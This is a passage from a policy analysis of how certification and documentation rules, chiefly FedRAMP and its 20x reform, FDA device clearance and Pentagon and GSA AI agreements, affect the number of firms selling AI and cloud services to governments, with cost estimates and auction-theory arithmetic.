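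In December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the regulation. Among other changes, certificates would no longer expire after five years, and notified bodies would review them periodically according to risk. That would spread the work out and prevent another wave of expiries. Companies that already hold certificates would benefit most, since a newcomer would still need its first one.

### Devices that use AI

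The FDA's public list of authorized AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries by mid-2025, about three-quarters of them in radiology, such as software that marks a possible stroke on a scan. GE HealthCare held the most, with 100, and other large scanner makers, such as Siemens Healthineers, were also near the top. GE HealthCare's share of about 8 percent adds only about 64 points to an HHI calculated from the list, so the field is not concentrated by product count. But the list does not record sales, and a company that already supplies a hospital's scanners can more easily sell it software.

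More than 95 percent of the listed devices came through the 510(k) route, which a small company can use for a fee of $7,163 and often without a new clinical trial. To show equivalence, a developer commonly runs its software on stored scans with known diagnoses and compares the accuracy with that of an earlier product. But a good result does not show whether radiologists make better decisions with the software, or whether it works as well on another hospital's scanners and patients.

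Small differences can also build up when reviewers judge each device against an earlier one. Suppose they accept a new product whose tumor detection rate is one percentage point lower than its predecessor's, because a difference that small could be chance. After ten rounds, the rate could be 10 points lower than the original's, although every developer had met the test. The FDA can ask for more data, but comparing a device with its predecessor does not guarantee that the first product was good.

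A developer that retrains its software after clearance may have to file again. American law now lets the FDA approve a plan for specified changes in advance, so that the developer doesn't need a new filing for each one. GSA's clause, by contrast, only requires prompt notice of a change that makes the model worse.

### One approval for every customer

The FDA decides whether a medical device may be sold, and hospitals and doctors decide whether to buy it, so one clearance lets a company sell throughout the United States. If the company spends $2 million on evidence and earns a 10 percent margin, it needs $20 million in sales to recover the money, or roughly $3,300 from each of about 6,000 hospitals. An AI vendor that spent the same amount to qualify for one agency, and earned the same margin, would need $20 million in sales to that agency.

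A device maker, like an app developer under the GDPR, can avoid the rules only by giving up the whole market they cover. A software company can stop bidding for government contracts much more easily, so the device studies may understate the risk to competition in government AI purchasing.

Agencies buying AI also lack the information that allowed the FDA to relax its rules selectively. The FDA's database holds about 9.7 million reports of device problems, sorted by device type, and the FDA used past injury rates to choose many of the types it moved to Class I. Agencies buying AI have no comparable record of product failures, so they cannot yet tell which products warrant lighter requirements.

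## Cloud services: thirteen years of costly approval, then a cheaper route

In 2011 the White House budget office, OMB, set up FedRAMP to review the security of cloud services, the computing and software that customers rent over the internet. A supplier would pass one review and every federal agency could reuse the result, much as one FDA clearance lets a device maker sell to every hospital in the United States. A chatbot that runs on its vendor's servers is a cloud service, so AI companies that sell to civilian agencies usually need FedRAMP approval.

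For most of its history FedRAMP was slow and hard to enter. GSA, which runs the program, announced a lighter approval route called FedRAMP 20x in March 2025 and opened it to all suppliers in the summer of 2026. The change allows a before-and-after comparison, although several other things changed at the same time.

### How the old route worked

The path through a sponsoring agency had six main steps, according to GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024):

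1. The supplier found a sponsor, an agency willing to review the product first.
2. The supplier wrote a system security plan describing the controls that protected the service.
3. An accredited outside assessor tested those controls and wrote a report.
4. The supplier drew up a schedule for fixing the weaknesses in the report.
5. The sponsor reviewed the whole package and, if it accepted the risk, issued an "authority to operate".
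6. FedRAMP's central office checked the assessment, asked for any further fixes and listed the service as approved.

Other agencies could then adopt the service based on the same package. In April 2023 the list included 300 services, and the 24 major agencies had issued 1,478 authorizations for them, or about five per service.

A supplier could instead apply to a board of chief information officers from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA. The board chose which services to review, partly based on how widely agencies already used them.

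### Why the sponsor rule favored firms with government customers

OMB required agencies to use approved cloud services, but a service could not get approval until an agency wanted it. A company with government customers could ask one of them to sponsor it. In the entry condition, a newcomer's chance of winning was close to zero until an agency agreed to sponsor it.

Agencies had good reason to refuse to sponsor cloud services. Most of the sponsorship costs GAO collected fell between $69,000 and $400,000 per service, and the Department of Veterans Affairs estimated about $380,000 for each of the 27 services it had sponsored. The sponsor paid this once, and every later agency got the review almost free. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, wrote in 2024 that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used. An agency that sponsors only one or two products a year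 will probably choose ones its staff already know.

Agencies also did not always comply with the requirement. Nine told OMB that they were using unapproved cloud services in early fiscal 2023. Officials at two departments gave GAO several reasons, including that some services had been in use since before FedRAMP existed. So an unapproved supplier that an agency already used could stay, while a new one had to find a sponsor.

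Suppliers could also lose their sponsor partway through the process. After agencies cut many contracts in 2025, FedRAMP had to open a temporary path for suppliers in this position, according to its *Choosing a Certification Path*.

### What approval cost

GAO asked 13 cloud providers about cost. Eight gave figures ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million, with a total of about $12.4 million and an average of $1.55 million. Three had no data and two did not answer.

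The eight counted different costs. Four left out their own staff and contractors. One provider's $367,000 covered only the assessor's fee, which is entirely an assurance cost. A small business reported $3 million, but that included labor, the assessor and rebuilding its systems to meet federal requirements, so much of it may have been the cost of meeting the standard rather than proving compliance. GAO warned that these were estimates, that few providers had tracked actual spending, and that without consistent data OMB could not tell whether it was reducing costs. Coalfire, which sells FedRAMP assessments, cites a study that puts the average initial cost at $2 million, including security tools.

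At a 10 percent profit margin, a supplier needs $15.5 million in sales to recover $1.55 million, and $3.67 million to recover the $367,000 assessor's fee alone. The Pentagon's estimate for a CMMC assessment is much lower, at $102,000, but a cloud service that many agencies share is a bigger target than one contractor's office network.

### The state of the program in late 2024

In a review of its own reform, FedRAMP (2025) described "a program operating in crisis" in October 2024, at the start of fiscal 2025. It had approved just over 350 services in 13 years. Nearly 90 more were waiting for a final review, which took over a year and sometimes almost two, and the program planned to complete 50 that fiscal year. The board of chief information officers had not functioned for nearly a year. A new supplier could expect the whole process to take two to three years, if it could find a sponsor.

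FedRAMP also acknowledged that its rules had in effect forced suppliers to build separate versions of their products for government. Nearly every service it approved in fiscal 2023 and 2024 was a government version, and it called these versions less effective and more expensive than the commercial ones. Building a second version adds a fixed cost, which is hardest to recover for suppliers with few federal sales.

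This account comes from officials who were promoting the replacement, so they had a reason to make the old program look bad. But GAO's count of 300 services in April 2023 is consistent with their total, and trade groups and members of Congress from both parties had complained about the delays.

### Clearing the queue

| Period | Approvals | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Five years to mid-2024 | Under 50 a year on average | Old route only |
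| Fiscal 2025 | 131 by the old route, 13 in the first 20x pilot | Nearly all staff working on the backlog |
| October 2025 to May 2026 | Net gain of about 8 | Backlog gone, 20x open only to selected suppliers, six-week government shutdown |
| August to early November 2026 | 8 full 20x certifications | 20x open to everyone |

Approvals nearly tripled in fiscal 2025, mainly because FedRAMP moved almost its entire staff onto the backlog and narrowed the final review. Reviewers now checked that agencies had the information to judge a service's risk, and no longer tried to eliminate the risk. Cheaper evidence contributed little, since the suppliers in the queue had already paid for their assessments under the old rules.

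By July 2025 the queue had shrunk from nearly 90 services to fewer than 15, according to FedRAMP (2025). Roughly 75 of the 131 old-route approvals therefore came from clearing the backlog, which the program can do only once. The number of new packages is a better guide to lasting supply. Suppliers had submitted 69 in the first ten months of the year, a modest rise in pace of about a quarter over the previous full-year record of 67.

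Shorter waits may explain some of it. The typical review time had dropped to under five weeks, so suppliers no longer had to pay compliance staff for a year or more while they waited.

The third row of the table is an estimate. Adding the 144 approvals of fiscal 2025 to the earlier total of about 350 gives about 494 approved services. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported 502 in May 2026, an increase of about eight. At the old average of nearly 50 a year, the list would have grown by about 30 in those months. Some services may have left the list, which would hide new approvals, and FedRAMP lost six weeks to the shutdown. Suppliers who expected a lighter route to open in 2026 also had reason not to start on the old one in 2025.

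### What 20x changed

Under 20x, a supplier needs no sponsor and applies directly to FedRAMP. 20x replaces most of the written descriptions with "Key Security Indicators", measurable outcomes that software can check. For example, instead of the paragraph it might have written under the old rules to explain that its staff log in with two factors, a supplier could run a daily script that queries the login system and reports any account without a second factor.

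FedRAMP tried the idea in two pilots. Twenty-six suppliers joined the first, which covered low-risk services (FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*). The second ran from November 2025 to March 2026 at the moderate level, where a breach could do serious harm, and drew 14 qualifying submissions. The consolidated rules of June 2026 turned the pilots into a regular route, and FedRAMP will stop accepting new applications through the old one after June 11, 2027 (FedRAMP's *Propelling Change*, 2026).

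The new rules sort services into classes. Classes B and C roughly match the old low and moderate levels, and Class D, for the most sensitive systems, is still to come. Class A is new, and a supplier can apply for it with a SOC 2 Type II report. This is an auditor's review of a company's controls over several months, which many software firms already buy for their commercial customers. Once a federal agency uses the product, the supplier has 12 months to begin moving to Class B or higher (FedRAMP (2026)).

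The order of events in Class A may matter more to a small firm than the automation, because the firm can find a customer before it pays for the full assessment. The Department of Veterans Affairs took the same approach in July 2026. *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the department's memo told staff not to state or imply in solicitations that a vendor must already be certified to compete or win. Vendors submit their security documents after the award.

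Suppose approval costs $300,000, the margin is 10 percent and the firm has a one-in-four chance of winning. If it must pay before bidding, the contract has to be worth more than $12 million to justify the expense. If it pays only after winning, $3 million is enough. In the second case, the government takes on the risk that the winner fails to qualify. The agency would then be without its software and would probably have to run a new competition.

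### Nobody knows whether it is cheaper

Suppliers still pay an outside assessor. 360 Advanced (2026), a compliance firm, announced in November that it had assessed a service run by the AI search company Perplexity, the first to earn a full Class C certification. Suppliers must also build the automated checks, which may take a few weeks of engineering for a company that already runs its systems through software. An older company with hand-managed servers might find paperwork cheaper than automation.

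The law requires FedRAMP to review assessment costs regularly, but the program admitted in *RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* that it had "no insight into these costs", because suppliers hire assessors privately. In January 2026 it proposed making suppliers report what they paid and how many hours the work took, for both approval routes. Thirty commenters objected or raised concerns, mainly that the figures were private business information and that reporting them would be a burden. Some predicted that companies would falsify the numbers. FedRAMP dropped the plan in February (*Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (2026)).

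That was a serious loss for anyone judging the reform. Requiring the numbers from both routes would have allowed a direct comparison, and data on the old route will be harder to recover once it closes. GAO's eight estimates are still about the best official figures available, but they cover only the old route, which GSA is abolishing.

### Who came in

*FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported that by early November 2026 there were seven Class A certifications and one Class C under the full rules, plus 12 Class B and about 14 Class C certifications from the pilots. Nearly 100 more products had started the process. The old route drew 77 new entries in all of fiscal 2025, so suppliers have been joining at about four times the earlier rate since listings opened in July. Some of the increase is demand that built up while suppliers waited, and some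 may be from suppliers that already had approval under the old route. Listing a product is also much easier than getting it certified.

AI suppliers and companies that sell compliance help stand out among the early entrants. The AI suppliers include OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, with Anthropic in the queue. The first four firms through the pilot included Vanta, which makes compliance software, and InfusionPoints, which sells a platform for getting other firms approved. Secureframe, another maker of compliance tools, came through the moderate pilot. FedRAMP largely chose this mix by limiting the second pilot to firms that had passed the first, AI services it had prioritized, and tools such as compliance software (FedRAMP (2026)).

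Small companies did get in, but it is impossible to say whether their share rose, because FedRAMP's totals don't separate services by company size or measure sales. FedRAMP said in November that agencies were already using the pilot products widely but that it lacked the data to show it. Since July 2026 its public marketplace has not displayed how many agencies have adopted each service (FedRAMP (2026)), so outsiders have lost a rough measure of which suppliers agencies choose.

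### Did security suffer?

Full 20x certifications date only from August 2026, too recently for anyone to have compared breaches under the old and new routes. However, some evidence suggests the old route performed poorly.

FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures* (2026) acknowledged that most approved suppliers were not properly following the program's long-standing rules for reporting security incidents. In 2025, messages about a federal emergency directive "systematically failed to reach" suppliers because nobody was monitoring their inboxes (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP now sends test messages every quarter, and suppliers must respond to keep their certification. Suppliers had spent hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars on approval under the old route. FedRAMP also used that route to approve a Microsoft cloud that its own reviewers doubted (Dudley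 and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"*). Extensive documentation evidently did not guarantee that anyone was monitoring a system after approval.

Agencies have also neglected their responsibilities. In June 2026, GAO recommended that the State Department, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration fully carry out continuous monitoring of their cloud services (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices*).

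Automated checks should help with this, since a daily test catches a setting changed last week that an annual audit may miss. But the supplier designs the checks, and they find only what somebody thought to measure. A script that skips contractors' accounts could report full compliance even if those accounts were insecure, so the assessor has to read the code as well as the result. In the second pilot, assessors complained that they did not know how deeply to test, and FedRAMP concluded that they needed more guidance.

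Class A carries a more obvious risk, because an agency could rely on a SOC 2 report for a year before the supplier starts a fuller assessment. SOC 2 reports were designed for commercial customers, and the company under review has a good deal of say over which controls the auditor examines. Relying on one may be sensible for a scheduling tool, but much less so for a product that handles medical records.

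### Inheritance

Under both the old and new routes, much of the saving for small suppliers comes from running their applications on a large cloud that already has approval. A cloud product has layers, with buildings, servers and networks at the bottom, operating systems and databases above them, and the application on top. The small company can rely on the large cloud's evidence for the lower layers, which FedRAMP users call inheriting controls.

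If a product needs evidence for 300 controls at an average of $2,000 each, the total cost is $600,000. If the host already covers 180 of them completely and does half the work on another 60, the small company pays in full for the remaining 60 and half for the shared 60, a total of $180,000. GovDataHosting, a hosting company, sells its service to software firms on this basis. InfusionPoints built its platform on AWS GovCloud, the part of Amazon's cloud reserved for government work, so a company that uses the platform inherits controls from both.

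The saving ties the small company to its host. If it moves to another cloud, it must redo the evidence for everything it inherited. The host, which may sell a rival product, can raise its prices knowing this. An outage or break-in at the host can affect every product that runs on it. The cheaper route may also strengthen the clouds that are already approved. Elevate, a consultancy, recommends 20x for services on certified infrastructure and the old route for companies that run their own infrastructure. The old route closes to new applicants in June 2027, and FedRAMP does not expect to offer Class D as a regular option until early 2027.

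A growing list of products can therefore depend on only a few clouds, just as many application vendors can depend on one developer's model. Since November 2026, each FedRAMP listing has shown the outside services its product depends on, so researchers could now measure how concentrated the underlying clouds are, but they would have to weight every product equally because the listings omit sales.

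### Britain's lighter gate

The British government took nearly the opposite approach with G-Cloud, a catalog of cloud services that it opened in 2012. A supplier applies during a set window, accepts standard terms and answers questions about its company and its services, including their security. Officials largely accept the security answers without checking them. Public bodies then search the catalog and buy from the supplier that best fits their needs, without a full tender. The catalog has listed several thousand suppliers at a time, whereas FedRAMP had approved 502 services by May 2026.

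Under this system, each buyer still has to decide for itself whether a supplier's security is good enough, and a hundred buyers may ask the same company the same questions. A hospital or local council without security staff may well settle for a supplier it already knows.

In official figures from the late 2010s, small and medium-sized firms made up about nine in ten G-Cloud suppliers but received a little under half of the money, so the average large supplier sold roughly ten times as much as the average small one. The small firms' share was still substantial, but much of it paid for consultants who helped departments move to the cloud. G-Cloud is therefore only a loose comparison for FedRAMP, where the product itself needs approval.

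Britain's lighter approval process did not produce many suppliers of cloud infrastructure either. The Competition and Markets Authority, the country's competition regulator, found in 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of Britain's public and private spending on cloud infrastructure. Those two shares add at least 1,800 points to the HHI. The regulator attributed this partly to the technical difficulty of switching clouds and the fees for moving data out, neither of which is related to security paperwork.

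## Why so few companies sell advanced AI to governments

Many cloud products run on a few approved clouds, and AI products also depend on an underlying model. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study of relationships among AI companies, sorts the companies into layers that include capital, hardware, infrastructure, data and models. Four layers matter most to a government buyer.

| Layer | What it supplies | Examples in the US government market |
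|---|---|---|
| Model developers | The trained model | OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta |
| Clouds | The servers that run the model | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle |
| Application vendors | A product for a particular job | Palantir, Perplexity, many small firms |
| Integrators and resellers | Installation, contract paperwork and billing | Booz Allen, Carahsoft |

A company can work in several layers. Google trains the Gemini models, runs them on its own cloud and sells them inside its office software. Perplexity mostly puts its own search and interface on top of other companies' models. OpenAI says it sells to agencies directly and through the reseller Carahsoft. Suppliers are scarce in the first two layers, which limits the choices of everyone above them.

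### The Pentagon's agreements

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, according to its AI office (CDAO, 2025). The Pentagon would spend the full $800 million only if it exercised every option (Breaking Defense, 2025). Documents that Biddle (2026) obtained through a lawsuit for *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* show that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to combat. The prototypes became the basis of the AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks.

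On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for those networks. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) lists them as SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Three of the eight already had 2025 awards, and three others mainly sell cloud services. Nvidia makes chips and some open models, and Reflection is a startup. The fourth 2025 winner, Anthropic, was not included because it had refused to drop limits on how the military could use its models.

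The Pentagon did not announce the contracts' values or detailed terms. In July, Senator Warren asked for the contracts and the selection criteria, and asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public (Warren, 2026, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*). The Pentagon therefore cannot have strictly required a public record of safe use.

The Pentagon has three main models for unclassified work. It opened GenAI.mil, a portal for all its staff, in December 2025, and 1.3 million people had used it by May 2026. Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini there on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

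### The near-free offers to civilian agencies

Through its OneGov program, GSA negotiates prices directly with technology companies for the whole government. In 2025 it secured AI at prices close to zero.

| Company | 2025 offer | Terms by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 for a year | Payment by usage, through 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 for a year | 40% off payment by usage, no minimum purchase |
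| Google | $0.47 per agency | Extended to November 15, 2026 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency for 18 months | The same, until March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency for 18 months | The same |

The newer terms come from *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) and *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026), and the xAI price comes from GSA (2025). FedScoop has also reported that the Department of Health and Human Services made a sole-source award, one without competing bids, to Anthropic.

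GSA's OneGov program did not sign a direct contract with a small business until October 2026. The company, (US)AI, is a Maryland firm that will discount its software licenses and pilot projects until September 2028 (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*).

The firm's name is easily confused with USAi, GSA's own platform, which gives agencies access to several developers' models. USAi was free from August 2025. *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (Bracken, 2026) reports that agencies now pay a platform fee plus usage charges. Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, said in a webinar that GSA handles most of the "boring" work of acquisition and testing. That helps an agency without AI staff, but it also means that small companies selling general chat interfaces lose a possible customer.

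### What the contract figures leave out

None of these figures shows how actual spending divides among developers. The four Pentagon ceilings are equal, and equal spending would give an HHI of 2,500, but the Pentagon need not spend equally. Near-free prices also make a sales-based index almost meaningless, because an agency that used Gemini a million times for 47 cents would count for less than one that paid a dollar for ChatGPT and never used it.

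GSA credits OneGov's AI agreements, which cover about 3.5 million employees, with saving about $1.4 billion, or about $400 per employee. This is an estimate of savings rather than spending, and it depends on what agencies would otherwise have paid. Federal spending records list the company that holds the contract, so if an agency buys Claude through a reseller, the reseller's name appears. GAO's count of small defense contractors does not separate out AI vendors.

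Usage data would be a better measure of concentration. The portals must already record how many requests go to each model, and publishing those totals would cost little.

### Computing and capital

Developers spend a great deal to train a model and little each time it is used. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training and $2 on computing for each million tokens, the word fragments that models process. If customers want 500 trillion tokens, a single developer serving all of them spends an average of $4 per million. If two developers split the market equally, each spends an average of $6, and if four do, each spends $10.

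A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek argued that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, while competition behind the leaders would be intense. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), they described fierce competition among the leading developers but still expected economies of scale to push the market toward concentration. They also worried that a dominant developer could extend its power into the applications built on its model.

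Cottier and colleagues (2024), at the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, or about 14 times every three years. Despite this growth, no single developer has come to dominate the market. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September 2026 that the leader changes every month and perhaps every week.

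Government sales are too small to change how many companies train leading AI models. A developer that collected the entire $200 million Pentagon ceiling at a 10 percent margin would earn $20 million, roughly a seventh of the cost of the 10^26-operation training run estimated earlier. At that margin, it would need well over $1 billion in government sales to recover the full cost of the run. The average FedRAMP cost in GAO's small sample, $1.55 million, is about one percent of the cost of the run. Companies train leading models for the commercial market, and the government chooses among the companies that survive in that market.

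This best explains the small number of developers, but not a shortage of application vendors, because they can rent a model and start with a few employees. Open-weight models also let a company sell AI without training or renting a model, if the agency finds the model good enough.

### Getting onto classified networks

To sell AI for classified work at the Pentagon, a company must run its software on servers cleared for secret or top-secret data, and its staff and buildings need security clearances. It cannot apply for a facility clearance on its own, because an agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it. Like FedRAMP's old sponsor rule, this favors companies that already have a government customer.

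Before 2026, only Anthropic's models had reached the Pentagon's classified workflows, DefenseScoop reported, and they got there through Palantir, which was already part of those workflows. With one supplier, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) for models in that market was 10,000, the maximum. Michael called this one of the Pentagon's mistakes, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", in Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Michael is a party to that dispute and has reason to stress the Pentagon's dependence on one supplier, but DefenseScoop's account supports the claim that it existed.

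On paper, the eight agreements gave the government more suppliers, but in May DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies had full authorization to operate on the networks. By September, about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models.

Even a well-funded company can wait a long time to get its product into government use. OpenAI won its Pentagon award in June 2025, and ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil, an unclassified portal, more than 14 months later. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon approved it after months of security testing. A startup with a year's cash could run out of money during the same wait.

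### Low prices and software agencies already own

The 2025 offers were almost certainly below cost, because a dollar cannot cover the computing that a large agency uses in a year. Under federal purchasing rules, contracting officers are supposed to guard against "buying in", which means bidding below cost in the hope of recovering the loss later through follow-on contracts or contract changes. Wilkinson reports that agencies now have to deal with their dependence on promotional prices.

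Several large companies made such offers at once, so none of them could expect to drive out the others. Smaller vendors selling a similar assistant were most at risk. One charging $10 a month per user would have had to ask a 10,000-person agency for $1.2 million a year when the agency could have ChatGPT for a dollar.

Payment by usage is less extreme but can still put a small vendor at a disadvantage. If its product uses $100,000 of tokens at list price, an agency with the 40 percent discount could buy the same tokens for $60,000, so the vendor would pay 67 percent more than the agency. The vendor could avoid this by running its product on the agency's account, if the terms allow it.

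Microsoft's advantage is that it can add AI to office software agencies already use. Its 2025 agreement with GSA gave agencies with its most expensive government license up to 12 months of its Copilot assistant at no extra cost, and staff could use Copilot inside their existing email and documents. A company that sells AI as a separate product has to persuade agencies to pay for and use another program. The research firm Omdia estimated in 2021 that Microsoft had 85 percent of the American public sector's office software, a figure Microsoft's rivals often cite. That share alone would add 7,225 points to the HHI for office software.

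Bundling probably matters most for everyday office assistants. A tool that reads X-rays for veterans' hospitals does not compete with Copilot, and a cheap assistant may even help the X-ray tool's seller by getting staff used to AI.

### Awards outside the usual competition

The 2025 Pentagon awards used prototype "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the standard purchasing rules, as The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts* explains. Congress created these agreements partly to attract companies that did not normally work with the Pentagon. If the Pentagon chose the participants competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can legally award a production contract without another competition. A company that missed the prototype stage may therefore never get to bid on the larger contract.

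Three of the four 2025 winners were on the 2026 list, and the fourth was absent because of a dispute over terms of use. This fits the idea that early awards lead to later ones, but those companies also had some of the best models and might have won an open competition. Paying four developers to work in parallel kept more of them in the market than one large award would have.

The clearest harm is to companies that were not yet ready in mid-2025. Reflection's entry shows that newcomers can still get in, but without published criteria, other startups cannot tell what they would have to do to follow it.

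### Were there more suppliers before the new rules?

The market had no more suppliers before the AI-specific requirements than after them, which suggests that the requirements did not cause the concentration. The Pentagon announced its last three frontier awards on July 14, 2025, nine days before the executive order on "unbiased AI". OMB's memo, GSA's clause and the White House accord came later. Before any of these, the main suppliers were already in place and only one developer had reached the classified networks.

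The timing does not rule out older security rules as a cause. FedRAMP dates from 2011, and when OpenAI and Anthropic offered their $1 deals, FedScoop noted that neither they nor xAI had a FedRAMP authorization of their own. FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use* reports that developers had usually reached agencies through clouds that already had approval, such as Google's and Microsoft's. Agencies could therefore still use the models, but the rules made developers depend on large clouds, some of which sell competing AI. The clouds gained a share of the business that the developers might otherwise have kept.

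Britain has no equivalent of FedRAMP or the GSA clause, yet in 2025 its government signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as well as with Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer. The comparison is rough because these agreements are mostly nonbinding and do not measure sales, but they involve largely the same companies that dominate the US federal market.

Assurance rules therefore seem to be a minor reason there are so few developers and a larger reason those developers depend on cloud providers. The rules' effect on application vendors is harder to judge, because the new rules arrived while prices were near zero and FedRAMP was making entry easier. The rules could still discourage future entrants.

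### The priority lane for AI services

On August 18, 2025 FedRAMP began reviewing some AI services ahead of others. According to FedRAMP (2025), a service had to offer a conversational assistant for routine use by federal workers and meet five conditions:

- It needed business features such as single sign-on and access controls.
- It had to keep government data separate and protected.
- At least five of the 24 largest agencies had to want it, or the council of agency chief information officers had to recommend it.
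- Agencies had to be able to buy it through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule.
- The supplier had to be able to meet the 20x security requirements within two months.

Companies in the lane got extra help from FedRAMP and could apply after the deadline for everyone else. They also qualified for the second 20x pilot, which was closed to most suppliers.

OpenAI was the first to enter FedRAMP's prioritized process, on September 2, 2025. It planned to finish by early November but was certified on January 9, 2026, about 18 weeks after entering. A government shutdown took up six of those weeks. FedScoop's *Perplexity becomes second AI platform cleared for FedRAMP prioritization* (2025) reported the second entrant, which finished on February 1. Google was probably the third. GSA expected three priority certifications in January, according to its *AI in action* (2025), and FedRAMP's *Gemini for Government*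 entry is dated January 21. All three companies finished within months, while the old route could take two or three years.

The lane helped agencies get popular assistants quickly, but its demand condition was like requiring five agency sponsors instead of the one required under the old rule. A company that can give its product away for a year can easily find five interested agencies. A 20-person company with a better assistant would struggle unless the agencies' chief information officers already knew of it. Perplexity was an application vendor rather than a leading model developer, but investors had valued it at about $20 billion.

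The first 20x pilot was open to any supplier. FedRAMP found that compliance tools were the largest category among the 26 applications, which suggests that lower barriers brought in companies the old route had kept out. But FedRAMP reviewed only 13 of the applications during the pilot, so staff time was scarce, and time spent on priority services left less for the other applicants.

### A documentation request, step by step

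Suppose a seven-person company sells the Department of Veterans Affairs a tool that drafts replies to veterans' letters. An integrator holds the prime contract. The tool runs on a model that a large developer trained and a cloud company hosts. Under the GSA clause, a contracting officer asks for the documents and testing methods that show the model is neutral.

1. The integrator has none of this information and passes the request to the small company.
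2. The small company can supply its instructions to the model, its filters and the tests it ran on sample letters. It does not know how the developer trained the model or tested it for political slant.
3. The cloud company knows how it runs the model but not how the developer trained it.
4. The developer has the answers. It may point to its public system card, which can summarize results without describing the tests in detail, and a small customer's standard contract is unlikely to entitle it to more.

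The clause applies only to subcontractors that handle government data. If the tool sends the letters to the developer's servers, the developer handles the data, and the integrator must collect its attestation. But if the cloud company runs the model in an isolated system, the developer never sees the letters. The obligation may then stop at the cloud company, even though only the developer can provide the answers.

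The small company could do its own tests, but they are expensive. Suppose it wants to know whether an update has raised the share of slanted answers from 2 to 4 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that change at the usual level of statistical confidence, it needs about 1,140 answers from each version, or 2,280 in all. Grading them at two minutes each takes a reviewer 76 hours. At $100 an hour and four updates a year, the grading costs $30,400 a year, slightly more than the profit on a $300,000 contract at a 10 percent margin.

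If the developer sells its own letter-writing assistant, it tests each update once and can use the results in every bid. It also decides how much of its evidence to share with competing vendors. The rule could therefore raise its rivals' costs even if nobody intended that.

Developers' advantage over vendors is limited partly because they earn money whenever a vendor's customers use their models, which gives them a reason to help vendors qualify. A general assistant is also a poor substitute for a product that applies benefit rules and connects to an agency's records, so the vendors most at risk are those that add little to the model. Nobody has yet shown that the clause has moved contracts from vendors to developers.

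GSA is well placed to get the evidence from developers itself because it already negotiates with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI under OneGov. It could make detailed testing documents a condition of those agreements and let any vendor that uses the same version of a model rely on the documents.

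## What the government loses when fewer firms bid

If documentation rules push some application vendors out of government work, agencies will receive fewer bids and probably pay more. How much more depends on how many bidders remain and how much their costs differ. It also depends on which firms leave, because a careless supplier can cost an agency more after the award than its low bid saved.

### The value of one more bidder

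Suppose firms compete for a contract by undercutting one another until only one remains. The price stops falling when the second-cheapest firm drops out, so the winner receives roughly that firm's cost. Let each firm's cost be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. On average, n such costs split the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 equal gaps. The expected price, which is the second-lowest cost, is therefore

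P = 2 ÷ (n + 1)

With a single bidder the formula gives 1, the most the agency would pay in this example.

| Bidders | Expected price | Expected price if one leaves | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 10% |

Losing one of n bidders raises the price by a fraction 1/n, so a rule that removes one firm from every tender does the most harm where few firms were bidding.

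Losing a bidder raises the price less when firms have similar costs. If costs range from $1 million to $2 million, going from three bidders to two raises the expected price by 11 percent, from $1.5 million to about $1.67 million. If they range only from $1 million to $1.1 million, the increase is about $17,000, or less than 2 percent.

The economists Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer proved in *Auctions versus Negotiations* (1996) that a plain auction with one extra bidder beats the best possible negotiation without that bidder. Suppose the software is worth 1 to the agency, and each firm's cost of supplying it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If only one firm sells it, the agency's best take-it-or-leave-it offer is 0.5, which the firm accepts half the time, for an expected gain of 0.25. With two firms and a simple auction, the agency always gets the software and pays 0.67 on average,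 for a gain of 0.33. The theorem assumes that the extra bidder is as good as the others and that the agency cares only about price.

### Fewer bids in Europe

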